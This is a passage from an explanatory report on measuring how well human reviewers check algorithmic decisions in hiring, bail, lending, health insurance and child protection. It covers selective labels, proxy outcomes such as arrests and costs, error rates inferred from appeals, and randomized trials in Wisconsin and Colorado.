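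The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed two tasks. Adding up numbers against the clock represented work, and a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money represented repaying a loan. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Their pay depended on how well one of their choices had done. A third of the professionals decided alone, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

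The generic AI's bias came from its data and inputs, not from individual errors planted by the researchers. The instructions warned participants that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as much as others followed the fair AI. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

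Participants did not follow either system very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues calculated that most participants would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time, which makes this one of the few experiments with professionals that measured the AI's performance alone. The calculation probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the researchers had built the models from data on the same 528 applicants. Still, people who had the AI earned no more than people who didn't, because they followed it too little to gain from its accuracy, though enough to take on its bias.

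The choices alone don't show whether participants overlooked the discrimination or accepted it. The generic system was more accurate in cross-validation (about 91 to 92 percent, against 84.5 percent for the other), and participants were paid for picking applicants who performed well, so they had a financial reason to follow its recommendations. Follow-up interviews, with only 13 volunteers, suggest that participants accepted the discrimination. Interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also said they needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

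Better training in reading X-rays might help radiologists catch more errors, but getting better at assessing applicants won't lead recruiters to reverse a decision they think the company wants. An employer that relies on human review to prevent discrimination would have to tell reviewers that preventing it is part of their job, and then check the pattern of their overrides.

### Choosing the reviewers

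Averages can hide differences between individual reviewers. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, where the advice was always wrong, scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so some participants did far better than others. Face recognition is a useful comparison, because people's ability to tell faces apart varies widely and a standard test can measure it.

CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), a university news article, describes a study that tested nearly 4,000 participants and compared their judgements of facial similarity with those of six recognition systems. The people who scored highest on the test agreed most with the systems. The lead author, David Dobolyi, said that an average person may be no better than a given system, and that organizations need to measure their reviewers' performance as well as the software's.

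The study measured agreement between people and software, not how well people review the software's decisions. Its participants had no planted false matches to find, so it gives neither a catch rate nor a false-override rate. High agreement may simply reflect that an accurate person and an accurate system are both usually right. But if the best reviewers also see faces in much the same way as the software, they may share some of its mistakes, which would make them less useful as a check than their test scores suggest. A police force or border agency could find out by mixing pairs of faces with known answers into its reviewers' ordinary work, including pairs that its own system gets wrong.

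## Outcomes that are missing or stand for something else

A police force can test its face reviewers on pairs of faces that it already knows match or don't match. Most agencies don't know the right answers for their real cases, so they judge a system by the outcomes they record afterwards. Some outcomes are missing because of the decision. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have offended on release. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes recorded only for cases decided one way. Agencies may also rely on a stand-in label, which is a recorded quantity used in place of the outcome that matters, such as arrests in place of crimes. Either problem can make human review look better or worse than it is.

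### A judge and an algorithm that each release 700 people

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants before trial, and 105 of those released (15 percent) offend. Officials want to know whether an algorithm would have done better, so they have it choose 700 people to release from the same 1,000 files.

| | Judge released | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm would release | 600 people, 72 offended | 100 people, outcome unknown |
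| Algorithm would detain | 100 people, 33 offended | 200 people, outcome unknown |

If none of the 100 people in the top right cell would have offended, the algorithm's rate would be 72 in 700, or 10.3 percent. If all 100 would have, the rate would be 172 in 700, or 24.6 percent. The judge's 15 percent lies within that range, so the records do not show which of the two is better.

The algorithm would have detained the 100 people in the bottom left cell, preventing 33 of them from offending. It therefore beats the judge if fewer than 33 of the 100 people whom only the judge detained would have offended. This holds however the officials weigh an offence against an unnecessary detention, because the judge and the algorithm release the same number of people. Each extra offender the algorithm releases therefore means one extra harmless person it detains.

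The 600 people whom both would release offended at a rate of 12 percent. If the 100 whom only the algorithm would release were like them, 12 would offend, and the algorithm would have the lower rate. But the judge may have detained those 100 because of something learned in court that is not in the file, in which case they may be much more dangerous than their scores indicate. Or the judge may have reacted to something irrelevant. The comparison depends on how good the judge's private information is, which is a large part of what the officials wanted to find out.

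*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made very small loans, where D'Amour was a student consultant. He could check the algorithm's decisions where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more lenient. D'Amour adds that the two kinds of error often hurt different people, since a bad loan mostly hurts the lender and a wrongful refusal mostly hurts the applicant.

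When a judge reviews an algorithm's recommendations, the records can show that it was a mistake to release a defendant against its advice, but never that it was a mistake to detain one, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. A very cautious judge can therefore build up a record with few visible mistakes.

### Comparing lenient with strict judges

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a remedy called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so that each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. A lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000, and 153 of them (17 percent) offend. Researchers take those 900 people, whose outcomes are all known, and remove the 200 that the algorithm rates most dangerous, as if they had been detained. If 69 of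 those 200 offended, then 84 of the remaining 700 did, a rate of 12 percent. Researchers can compare this with the 15 percent for the stricter judge in the first example, who also released 700 of 1,000.

The comparison is fair only if the court actually assigns cases at random. Contraction also doesn't work for an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge does.

Contraction tests the combination of a lenient judge and an algorithm. The calculation excludes the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained, so if the judge used private information to pick them out, the benefit is wrongly attributed to the algorithm. Used alone, the algorithm might have released 30 of those 100 people. Its own rate would then have 30 unknown outcomes among 700, an uncertainty of 4.3 percentage points, which is still much smaller than the 14.3 points in the first example. The method works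 best when the algorithm would also have detained most of the people whom the lenient judge detained.

D'Amour explains how a newer method by Ben-Michael and colleagues can narrow the range further by combining outcomes from two groups of decision-makers, instead of using only those from the more lenient group.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

If a judge released every defendant, no outcomes would be missing. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) estimates what would happen to the defendants of such a "supremely lenient" judge. It uses data on New York City's bail judges, who are assigned cases almost at random, and extends the trend among those with high release rates.

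Suppose that a judge releases 70 percent of defendants, and 15 percent of those released offend. For judges who release 80 and 90 percent, the figures are 16 and 17 percent. A straight line through these points reaches 18 percent when everyone is released, or about 180 of every 1,000 defendants. The first judge would release 700 of those 1,000, and 105 of them would offend. That leaves 75 of the 300 detained defendants, or 25 percent, who would have offended if released.

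This estimate does not show how many of the 75 are among the 100 people whom the algorithm would have released. If all of them are, the algorithm's rate would be 21 percent, which is worse than the judge's. But if those 100 are no more dangerous on average than the other 200 detained people, whom the algorithm would also have detained, then at most 25 of them would offend. That is below the break-even point of 33, so the algorithm would do better than the judge. The 100 would meet this condition if the algorithm's scores were of any use in predicting who would offend among detained people.

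Arnold and his co-authors also extrapolated how misconduct relates to each input the algorithm uses. They found that a conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Their corrected algorithm removed that gap and reduced the mean squared error of the predictions by 12.1 percent.

The method allows judges to disagree about who is dangerous, but it assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge. In the example, the last 100 defendants, whom even the lenient judge detained, could include anywhere from 0 to 100 offenders. Without assuming a straight line, we can tell from the records only that between 15.3 and 25.3 percent of all defendants would offend. If lenient judges detain only people who are plainly dangerous, the true figure could be well above 18 percent.

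### Reporting a range

Researchers can also report a range of results instead of a single estimate. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) present a method for this in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. The researcher states how much people with missing outcomes might differ from people with the same recorded characteristics whose outcomes are known, and the method gives the range of results consistent with that assumption.

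In the first example, suppose that released people with the same characteristics as the 100 offended at a rate of 12 percent. A researcher might assume that the judge used private information to detain people who were up to 10 percentage points more likely to offend. Between 12 and 22 of the 100 would then offend if released, and the algorithm's rate would be between 12.0 and 13.4 percent, which is lower than the judge's across that range. The algorithm would stop being better only if the difference exceeded 21 points. Readers who know the court can decide whether its judges could identify people with so much higher a risk.

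Rambachan and his co-authors applied the method to personal loans at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored private information suggested that a standard credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how large the unrecorded differences would have to be for that gap to disappear.

Researchers can derive some limits from the random assignment of cases to judges instead of guessing, and other records may supply more. For example, a bank might check whether applicants it rejected later defaulted on credit from another lender.

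But some assumption is unavoidable. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that if the missing outcomes could take any value, no pattern of release decisions can show that a judge predicts badly. A judge who detains apparently safe people might know something that the researcher doesn't, or might have different aims. Rambachan makes the question testable by limiting the values the missing outcomes can take and assuming that some facts about a defendant affect only the judge's predictions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still needs assumptions to obtain a single answer, including that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing. When the judge has seen more than the record contains, it obtains ranges instead, and only for certain ways of counting errors.

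An agency can avoid much of this by deciding some cases at random, where the law and ethics allow it.

### Loans, police searches and medical tests

Missing outcomes can also affect the next version of a system. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies decision-makers who repeatedly publish a model, accept people who score above a threshold, and retrain the model on what they observe. The naive solution is to use only the accepted cases, which do not represent everyone who applied. If a lender's model wrongly rejects nearly all self-employed people, for example, the lender will collect almost no evidence that they repay. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2020) describes a similar gap in police records, since police may learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if an officer decides to search them.

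In medicine, the problem is called verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients they already suspect of having the disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of this bias to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and an algorithm flags 80 of them, along with 90 healthy people. Doctors test everyone the algorithm flagged but only one in ten of the other 830, so they find the 80 flagged cases and about 2 of the 20 that the algorithm missed. In the records, the algorithm appears to have detected 80 of the 82 known cases, or 98 percent, but it actually detected 80 percent of all cases.

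If the doctors had chosen the one in ten at random, a statistician could correct this by counting each missed case ten times. The Department for Work and Pensions' random sample of low-risk requests works on the same principle. But doctors rarely choose patients at random. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* concerns an algorithm that uses recordings of the heart's electrical activity to look for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Whether a patient gets the definitive test depends partly on clinical information that the recording doesn't contain. A patient with severe chest pain may be tested when another with the same normal recording is not, so counting each missed case ten times would probably give too high a total.

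Performance is hardest to measure when the decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect a patient in a coma never to recover, nobody will learn whether they were right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates a model that predicts recovery after cardiac arrest. It applies the usual measures of accuracy where the outcome is certain, and compares the model's predictions for the other patients with experts' guesses about what would have happened. This is better than leaving those patients out, but the guesses come from the same profession whose predictions led to the missing outcomes.

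### Health costs in place of illness

A complete set of records can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. The best-known example comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use algorithms to find patients who need extra help with complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that predicted each patient's future health costs. Costs are easy to get from billing records, and sicker people generally cost more.

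Unequal access to care weakens the connection between cost and need, because less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need. At any given risk score, Black patients were therefore considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Slides on the study hosted by SCAN Health Plan, an American insurer, put the scale at 70 million patients a year for this software alone. They also note that the algorithm predicted costs accurately, so testing its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the problem.

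A stand-in label can also turn a reviewer's good decisions into recorded errors. For example, two patients may be equally ill, but one lives near a clinic and costs $9,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $3,000. The algorithm puts the first near the top of the list and the second near the bottom. A nurse who knows both patients moves the second one up. If the hospital judges the nurse by next year's costs, this will count as a false override.

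Nobody can detect this kind of fault from the label alone. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data do not show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from a biased label. It suggests comparing the label with other measures of health, having experts closely examine a subset of records, or running a dedicated experiment. Obermeyer and his colleagues could make the comparison because they had direct measures of patients' illnesses as well as their bills.

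### Arrest in place of crime

Courts and probation services have a similar difficulty. They know whom the police arrested but seldom know who committed a crime, because some offenders are never caught and some people are arrested for things they did not do.

Suppose 20 percent of the people on probation in each of two districts reoffend. Police catch 60 percent of the offenders in the first district, which they patrol heavily, and 30 percent in the second. Arrest rates will be 12 and 6 percent. An algorithm trained on arrests will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, and its predictions will match new arrest data. A probation officer who rated the districts as equally risky would be right about crime but would predict arrests less accurately than the algorithm.

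Adding the district in this example would raise the algorithm's measured accuracy but make its predictions of crime worse, because the district helps predict arrest but not crime. The example therefore also casts doubt on a widely shared view, described in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, that developers should give an algorithm all the data they have because it will use the informative facts and discard the rest.

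Using arrest as the outcome also affects measures of fairness. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) summarizes the news organization ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a risk tool used in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS made errors about equally often for Black and white defendants overall. But among defendants who were not re-arrested, it rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. If police catch offenders from the two groups at different rates, "not re-arrested" does not mean the same thing for both.

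The remedies for missing outcomes don't solve the problem of stand-in labels. Arnold and his colleagues count re-arrest as misconduct, and that label would still be a stand-in even if a judge released everyone. They also count failure to appear in court, which is less vulnerable to this problem because the court can see who is absent. Studies of whether reviewers improve predictions could report the two outcomes separately. If overrides seemed harmful when measured by re-arrest but not by failure to appear, that would suggest a problem with the re-arrest label.

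### When the reviewer's decision counts as the right answer

Some agencies have no later outcome to record, so they compare the machine's output with people's decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions does this with its fraud model, and researchers who predict court rulings do something similar. *Predicting Brazilian Court Decisions* reviews models for several countries, including one that was 93.2 percent accurate on Turkish tax cases and one that was 59 percent accurate for the Supreme Court of the Philippines. These figures are a fair measure of how well a model forecasts rulings, which could be useful to a lawyer, but not of how well it would decide cases, because a model that reproduced every ruling, including the mistaken ones, would score 100 percent.

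Suppose that officials are right in 85 percent of cases and a machine is right in 95 percent, that their errors are unrelated, and that each case has only two possible answers. The machine will agree with the officials 81.5 percent of the time. If the agency treats the officials' decisions as the truth, it will record an accuracy of 81.5 percent for the machine and 100 percent for the officials. By this measure, the machine can never score higher than the officials, and it can equal them only by repeating all their errors.

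This method inflates the measured performance of human review even more. If the final decision is correct by definition, every override counts as correcting an error. The catch rate is 100 percent and the false-override rate is zero, even if the official decided each case by tossing a coin.

The bias runs the other way if officials see the machine's answer first and tend to accept it, because their agreement then makes the machine look more accurate than it is. For example, users of the Catalan prison tool RisCanvi agree with it very often, which could mean that the tool is nearly always right or that they seldom question it.

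*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* applies the same method to language models that grade AI-generated answers about health, comparing their marks with a consensus of human graders. It calls a model "harsh" if the model tends to give lower marks than the human graders and "lenient" if it tends to give higher ones. This helps in deciding whether a model can take over the graders' work, but a model would also count as harsh if it marked down real mistakes that the graders had missed.

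Agencies can improve the answer key by having several people judge each case independently, without seeing the machine's output. If three officials who are each right 85 percent of the time make unrelated errors, their majority is right 94 percent of the time. But people with the same training often make the same mistakes, and a majority vote does not remove those. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes where the experts consistently agree. It recommends training a model on these filled-in outcomes only when there is reason to believe the agreement comes from expertise.

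Experts sometimes disagree too much to provide an answer key. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports that no key existed for its study of insurance claims, and that the researchers could not credibly produce one because the answers would have depended on which experts they asked. It also warns against simply using outcomes instead, because, as Hullman and colleagues argued, a good decision can turn out badly. Bad luck averages out over many cases, but an agency that reviews only its scandals will blame people for bad luck. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) warns that even a good accuracy score for a model gives little assurance that people who use its predictions will make decisions with better results.

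### Error rates drawn from appeals

Appeals seem to show which decisions were wrong, because a second person looks at the case and may have new evidence. Critics of automated systems often cite the share of appeals that succeed as an error rate. A prominent example concerns nH Predict, a tool that predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. The families of two dead patients sued in November 2023. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool to cut off payment for care under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health insurance for older Americans. It also alleges that UnitedHealth knew the tool had "a 90% error rate".

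The complaint derives this figure from appeals. It alleges that the insurer or a federal administrative judge reverses over 90 percent of denials. It makes this claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but have not yet proved. It also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If both claims are true, the 90 percent must refer only to denials that were appealed.

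The two figures together give almost no information about the tool's accuracy. Out of 10,000 denials, 20 people would appeal and 18 would win. If all 20 appeals were decided correctly, at least 18 denials were wrong and at least 2 were right, so the error rate among denials could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent.

The 0.2 percent figure is also doubtful because the complaint takes it from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, a different kind of insurance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), a report by the American health policy organization KFF, gives better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for advance approval of care in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these denials, and 80.7 percent of the appeals succeeded at least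 in part, so insurers reversed about 9 percent of all denials. The table shows how the overall error rate depends on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong, if the appeals were decided correctly.

| Assumption about denials that nobody appealed | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| None were wrong | 9% |
| Wrong a tenth as often as appealed denials | 16% |
| Wrong half as often | 45% |
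| Wrong equally often | 81% |
| All were wrong | 98% |

People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so 81 percent is probably too high. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, however strong their case, and the complaint accuses UnitedHealth of relying on that. The share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6 percent at one insurer to 19.9 percent at another, which suggests that whether people appeal depends on much more than whether the denial was correct.

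A successful appeal does not always mean that the first decision was a mistake, either. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the patient's doctor supplied later. If so, the machine or official may have decided correctly on the information available, although the patient still had to wait. An insurer may also wrongly reject an appeal, and Medicare Advantage patients appeal first to the insurer that denied the request. Using these figures to judge the first decisions therefore also means assuming that the reviewer was right.

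Appeal success rates vary too much between programmes to work as a general measure of error. In government-run traditional Medicare, 28.7 percent of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022. For 2025, MedCity News (2026) reports KFF figures of about 67 percent in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in the federal Affordable Care Act marketplace. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* explains that new reporting requirements took effect, so part of the drop from 80.7 percent in Medicare Advantage may come from how insurers count rather than from better decisions.

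None of these figures isolates nH Predict, because they cover all services and do not separate decisions that involved an algorithm from those that didn't. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the plaintiffs' account of the tool and notes that the court has dismissed most of their claims and has not certified the case as a class action. The 90 percent figure therefore remains an allegation. Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026) reports that a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm, which may provide more evidence.

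The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing-home stays within 1 percent of the length the tool predicted, and disciplined employees who departed from its predictions. If that is true, employees would have corrected few wrong predictions before a patient appealed. The reversals would then reflect the work of reviewers who were not free to override the tool, and would be weak evidence of what freer reviewers could have achieved.

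An insurer or regulator could measure the error rate more directly. It could draw 400 denials at random, whether or not anyone had appealed, and ask independent doctors to judge each one from the full medical record without seeing the tool's prediction. A sample of that size would estimate the share of denials the doctors considered wrong to within about five percentage points. The doctors would sometimes be mistaken too, but their judgments would cover patients who never appealed.

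## Randomized trials in courts, child protection, banking and screening

Rechecking a sample of decisions, as an insurer could do with its denials, shows how often a system is wrong, but not how often a different arrangement would have been wrong on the same cases. A randomized trial can compare arrangements because it assigns cases to them at random, so the groups differ only by luck. But most trials in courts and public agencies randomize only whether an official sees the machine's advice, which tests augmentation. The machine never decides a case by itself in these trials, so researchers have to estimate how it would have performed alone from cases that people decided.

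### A judge with and without a risk score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomized whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at a defendant's first hearing. The PSA uses the defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge chooses between cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money to go free, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

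Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. They count a signature bond as a mistake if the defendant then committed a new crime, and cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would not have committed one on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake because of selective labels, but randomization lets researchers work out whether the score made such mistakes more or less common. An invented example with 1,000 cases in each group shows how.

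| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 650 | 640 |
| Cash bail, behaviour without bail unknown | 200 | 220 |

The two groups are alike, so apart from chance they contain the same number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. If ten fewer of those people got a signature bond, ten more must have got cash bail. The score therefore prevented ten mistakes of the first kind and caused ten of the second, so the judge's accuracy did not change. This calculation works even though the total number of mistakes in each group is unknown.

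In the real trial, the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases when the recommendation was hidden. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.7 to 9.5, but made no statistically significant difference to either kind of mistake or to their total.

Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these estimates as relatively precise, but the trial could have missed a useful improvement. Suppose the judge gave signature bonds to three-quarters of defendants and a quarter of those defendants committed new crimes. With about 945 cases in each group, the margin of error for accuracy would be around seven percentage points before any statistical adjustment. If the only decisions that changed were the 5.6 percent that moved towards the recommendation, accuracy could have risen by at most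 5.6 points, which is within that margin, even if every change was right. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the score changed few decisions than that those changes were useless.

### Reconstructing the score's own decisions

As in the earlier example of a judge and an algorithm, only the cases where the judge and the score disagree matter. Suppose they disagree on 290 of 1,000 defendants whom the judge assessed without the score.

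| Disagreement | Defendants | New crime on a signature bond |
|---|---|---|
| Score recommends cash bail, judge gave a signature bond | 200 | 60 |
| Score recommends a signature bond, judge imposed cash bail | 90 | Unknown |

In the first row, following the score would avoid 60 mistakes and add 140 unnecessary bail decisions, a net increase of 80 errors. In the second row, it would remove 90 errors if none of the 90 defendants would have offended, or add 90 if all of them would. The score alone therefore makes between 10 fewer and 170 more errors than the judge, so either could be more accurate. But if an unnecessary bail decision counts for more than 1.2 times as much as a missed offender, the judge does better whatever those 90 would have done.

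Data from the group in which the judge saw the score can narrow the range. If the judge imposed cash bail on only 70 of the people in that group who would be released under the score, only 70 outcomes are missing there. Because the groups are alike, this limits the uncertainty for both, and the range shrinks from 180 errors to at most 140. This method doesn't require assumptions about what the judge knew or why the judge disagreed.

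Applied to the real data, the method showed that the PSA alone would impose substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge, with no clear difference in missed offenders. The judge was preferable if an unnecessary bail decision counted for at least 1.78 times as much as a missed offender. Below that weight, the data did not show which was better overall, and they did not favour the PSA alone at any weight between 0.01 and 100. Results were similar when the PSA alone was compared with the judge who could see the score, which is the comparison that tests human review.

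The trial therefore doesn't settle the question for someone who thinks a new crime is worse than an unnecessary bail decision. The result also depends on the formula that turns scores into recommendations. A county could keep the same scores and recommend cash bail less often, which might remove some of the judge's advantage. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open-source language model, on the same facts. It too was harsher than the judge, but it is an old model and had none of the information a judge gets from a hearing.

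They then looked for types of case in which the judge should see the PSA's recommendation. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with high scores on all three risks, which reduced the error rate by just one percentage point compared with never showing it.

This trial's results may not apply to other courts. The analysis covers about 40 percent of the enrolled cases, and its authors call it an illustration of their method rather than a final result. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) notes that an earlier analysis of the same experiment evaluated only one judge. The definition of a mistake is also incomplete, because it considers what a defendant would do without bail but ignores whether bail would change that. Requiring bail for a defendant who would offend either way therefore counts as a correct decision.

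### A risk score for child protection teams

Grimon and Mills ran a trial in a large Colorado county. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discuss new reports of child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate, investigating about 30 percent. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. For households chosen at random, teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The chance of placement was under 0.5 percent for a score of 1 and 48 percent for a score of 20. The model's AUC was 0.76.

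The score summarized families' past contact with the agency but did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read out. By design, then, the workers had information the model lacked. They knew what the model included and did not have to follow the score or even look at it, though their notes recorded it in at least 73 percent of cases where it was available.

The researchers measured the results using statewide hospital records. These exist whether or not the agency investigated a family, so they avoid much of the problem of missing outcomes. They also depend less on the agency's behaviour than foster-care placements would. The table shows the six outcomes the researchers chose in advance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect.

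| Hospital visits per 1,000 children | Without the tool | Estimated change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 543 | −69 | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 166 | −34 | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 137 | −16 | 0.335 |
| Substance exposure or abuse | 79 | −34 | 0.063 |
| Intentional injuries | 15 | −5 | 0.142 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 12 | −2 | 0.585 |

Injury admissions fell by 21 percent (an earlier version of the paper said 29 percent). All six outcomes moved in the right direction, but none of the changes was statistically significant at the 0.05 level on its own. An equally weighted index of the six fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), but the researchers had not specified the index in advance. Counting each relevant hospital visit once, instead of using the index, gives a 13 percent reduction (p = 0.100).

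The tool's most striking effect was to reduce the number of children with harm scores in the highest 1 percent, from about 15 per 1,000 in the control group to about six. This result is statistically strong (p = 0.004), but the researchers did not plan the test in advance, and the result rests on a difference of about 20 children. A placebo check gives some reassurance, because when a technical fault hid the score from a team that should have seen it, children's outcomes were similar to those in the control group.

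These results are fairly good evidence of augmentation in this county, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. The tool had no detectable effect on new reports to the agency or on foster-care placements, but the trial was too small to provide much evidence about placements.

### How workers used a score they did not follow

Teams with the tool investigated almost the same share of children at each score as teams without it. They did not investigate more families overall or shift their investigations towards children with high scores. An agency that measured success by how closely staff followed the model would have concluded that they were ignoring it.

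Yet the teams seem to have chosen better. Among children they decided not to investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool, though the difference was just short of statistical significance at the 0.05 level. Among children they did investigate, investigators found injuries in 11 percent with the tool, compared with 6 percent without it. Investigators did not normally see the score, so the increase probably reflects which children the teams picked rather than a more thorough search.

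A high score does not necessarily mean that another visit would help. About 30 percent of children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year. Workers must also follow the law, which requires them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history. It also forbids an investigation when the new report does not describe abuse or neglect, even if the family has a long history.

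Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's records and let them concentrate on what had changed. The meeting notes offer some support for this. With the tool, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody and 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Almost all of the reduction in harm was in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

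This explanation requires the investigations to have been very effective. Teams did not investigate 70 percent of the children in the sample. If the 0.06 fall in those children's harm index came from moving riskier children into the investigated 30 percent, the potential harm in that smaller group must have risen by about 0.14. For harm to fall by 0.05 across the whole sample, investigations would have had to prevent all of that extra harm and slightly more. The margins of error are wide, so the true effects could be smaller and easier to reconcile with each other. It would be unwise to expect another agency to get the full benefit.

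The trial also can't fully separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the reminder. A screen that prompted teams to discuss family history without showing any number might have worked as well. If so, the tool would still be worth having, but the trial would be weaker evidence about what happens when people combine their judgement with a machine's.

### Could the child protection score have decided alone?

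For their machine-alone comparison, Grimon and Mills assumed a rule of investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They estimated what would have happened under this rule to children in the control group, whose teams had not seen the score.

| | Team investigated | Team did not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool would investigate | Use the recorded outcome | Subtract an assumed benefit from the recorded harm |
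| Tool would not investigate | Assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit | Use the recorded outcome |

The assumption in the bottom left cell favours the tool because it means skipping a visit never hurts a child. In the top right cell, the researchers tried a range of benefits and never let harm fall below zero hospital visits. The result is a best case for the tool alone, at least for a given benefit.

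When the assumed benefit of an investigation was less than one standard deviation of the harm index, the range the researchers consider realistic, children did better under the combined system than in this best case, but the difference was not statistically significant. With larger assumed benefits, the two were about equal. Grimon and Mills conclude that people with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone. Because the assumptions favour the machine, a near tie supports their conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence than a trial in which the machine made the decisions.

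A second test concerned whether the agency should have required an investigation for every child with a top score. Among children who scored 20 and whom the team did not investigate, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool, but only 0.1 above average when they had it. Requiring investigations might therefore have helped teams that worked without the score, but teams that could see it had already found most of the children such a rule would catch.

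Both tests concern a tool that was never designed to make decisions. Its score left out the new allegation, which is often the most important fact in the case. An agency that wanted a machine to act alone would presumably give it the text of the report, and such a machine might do much better. The trial therefore supports the narrower claim that people who hear the allegation can improve on a score that omits it, as the theory of private information would predict.

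Comparing who gets investigated requires fewer assumptions, because the scores alone determine which children the tool would select. Following the scores alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, apparently without preventing more harm to them. Giving teams the tool seems to have reduced investigations of Black children with low scores, whom control-group teams had investigated far more often than other children with similar scores. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this analysis had as few as 23 children, so the size of that reduction is very uncertain.

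### Douglas County and Northampton County

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), in *Algorithms and Decision-making*, studied a similar tool in Douglas County, also in Colorado. According to Grimon and Mills, that trial found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates, but it was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes. The Covid pandemic also disrupted the trial.

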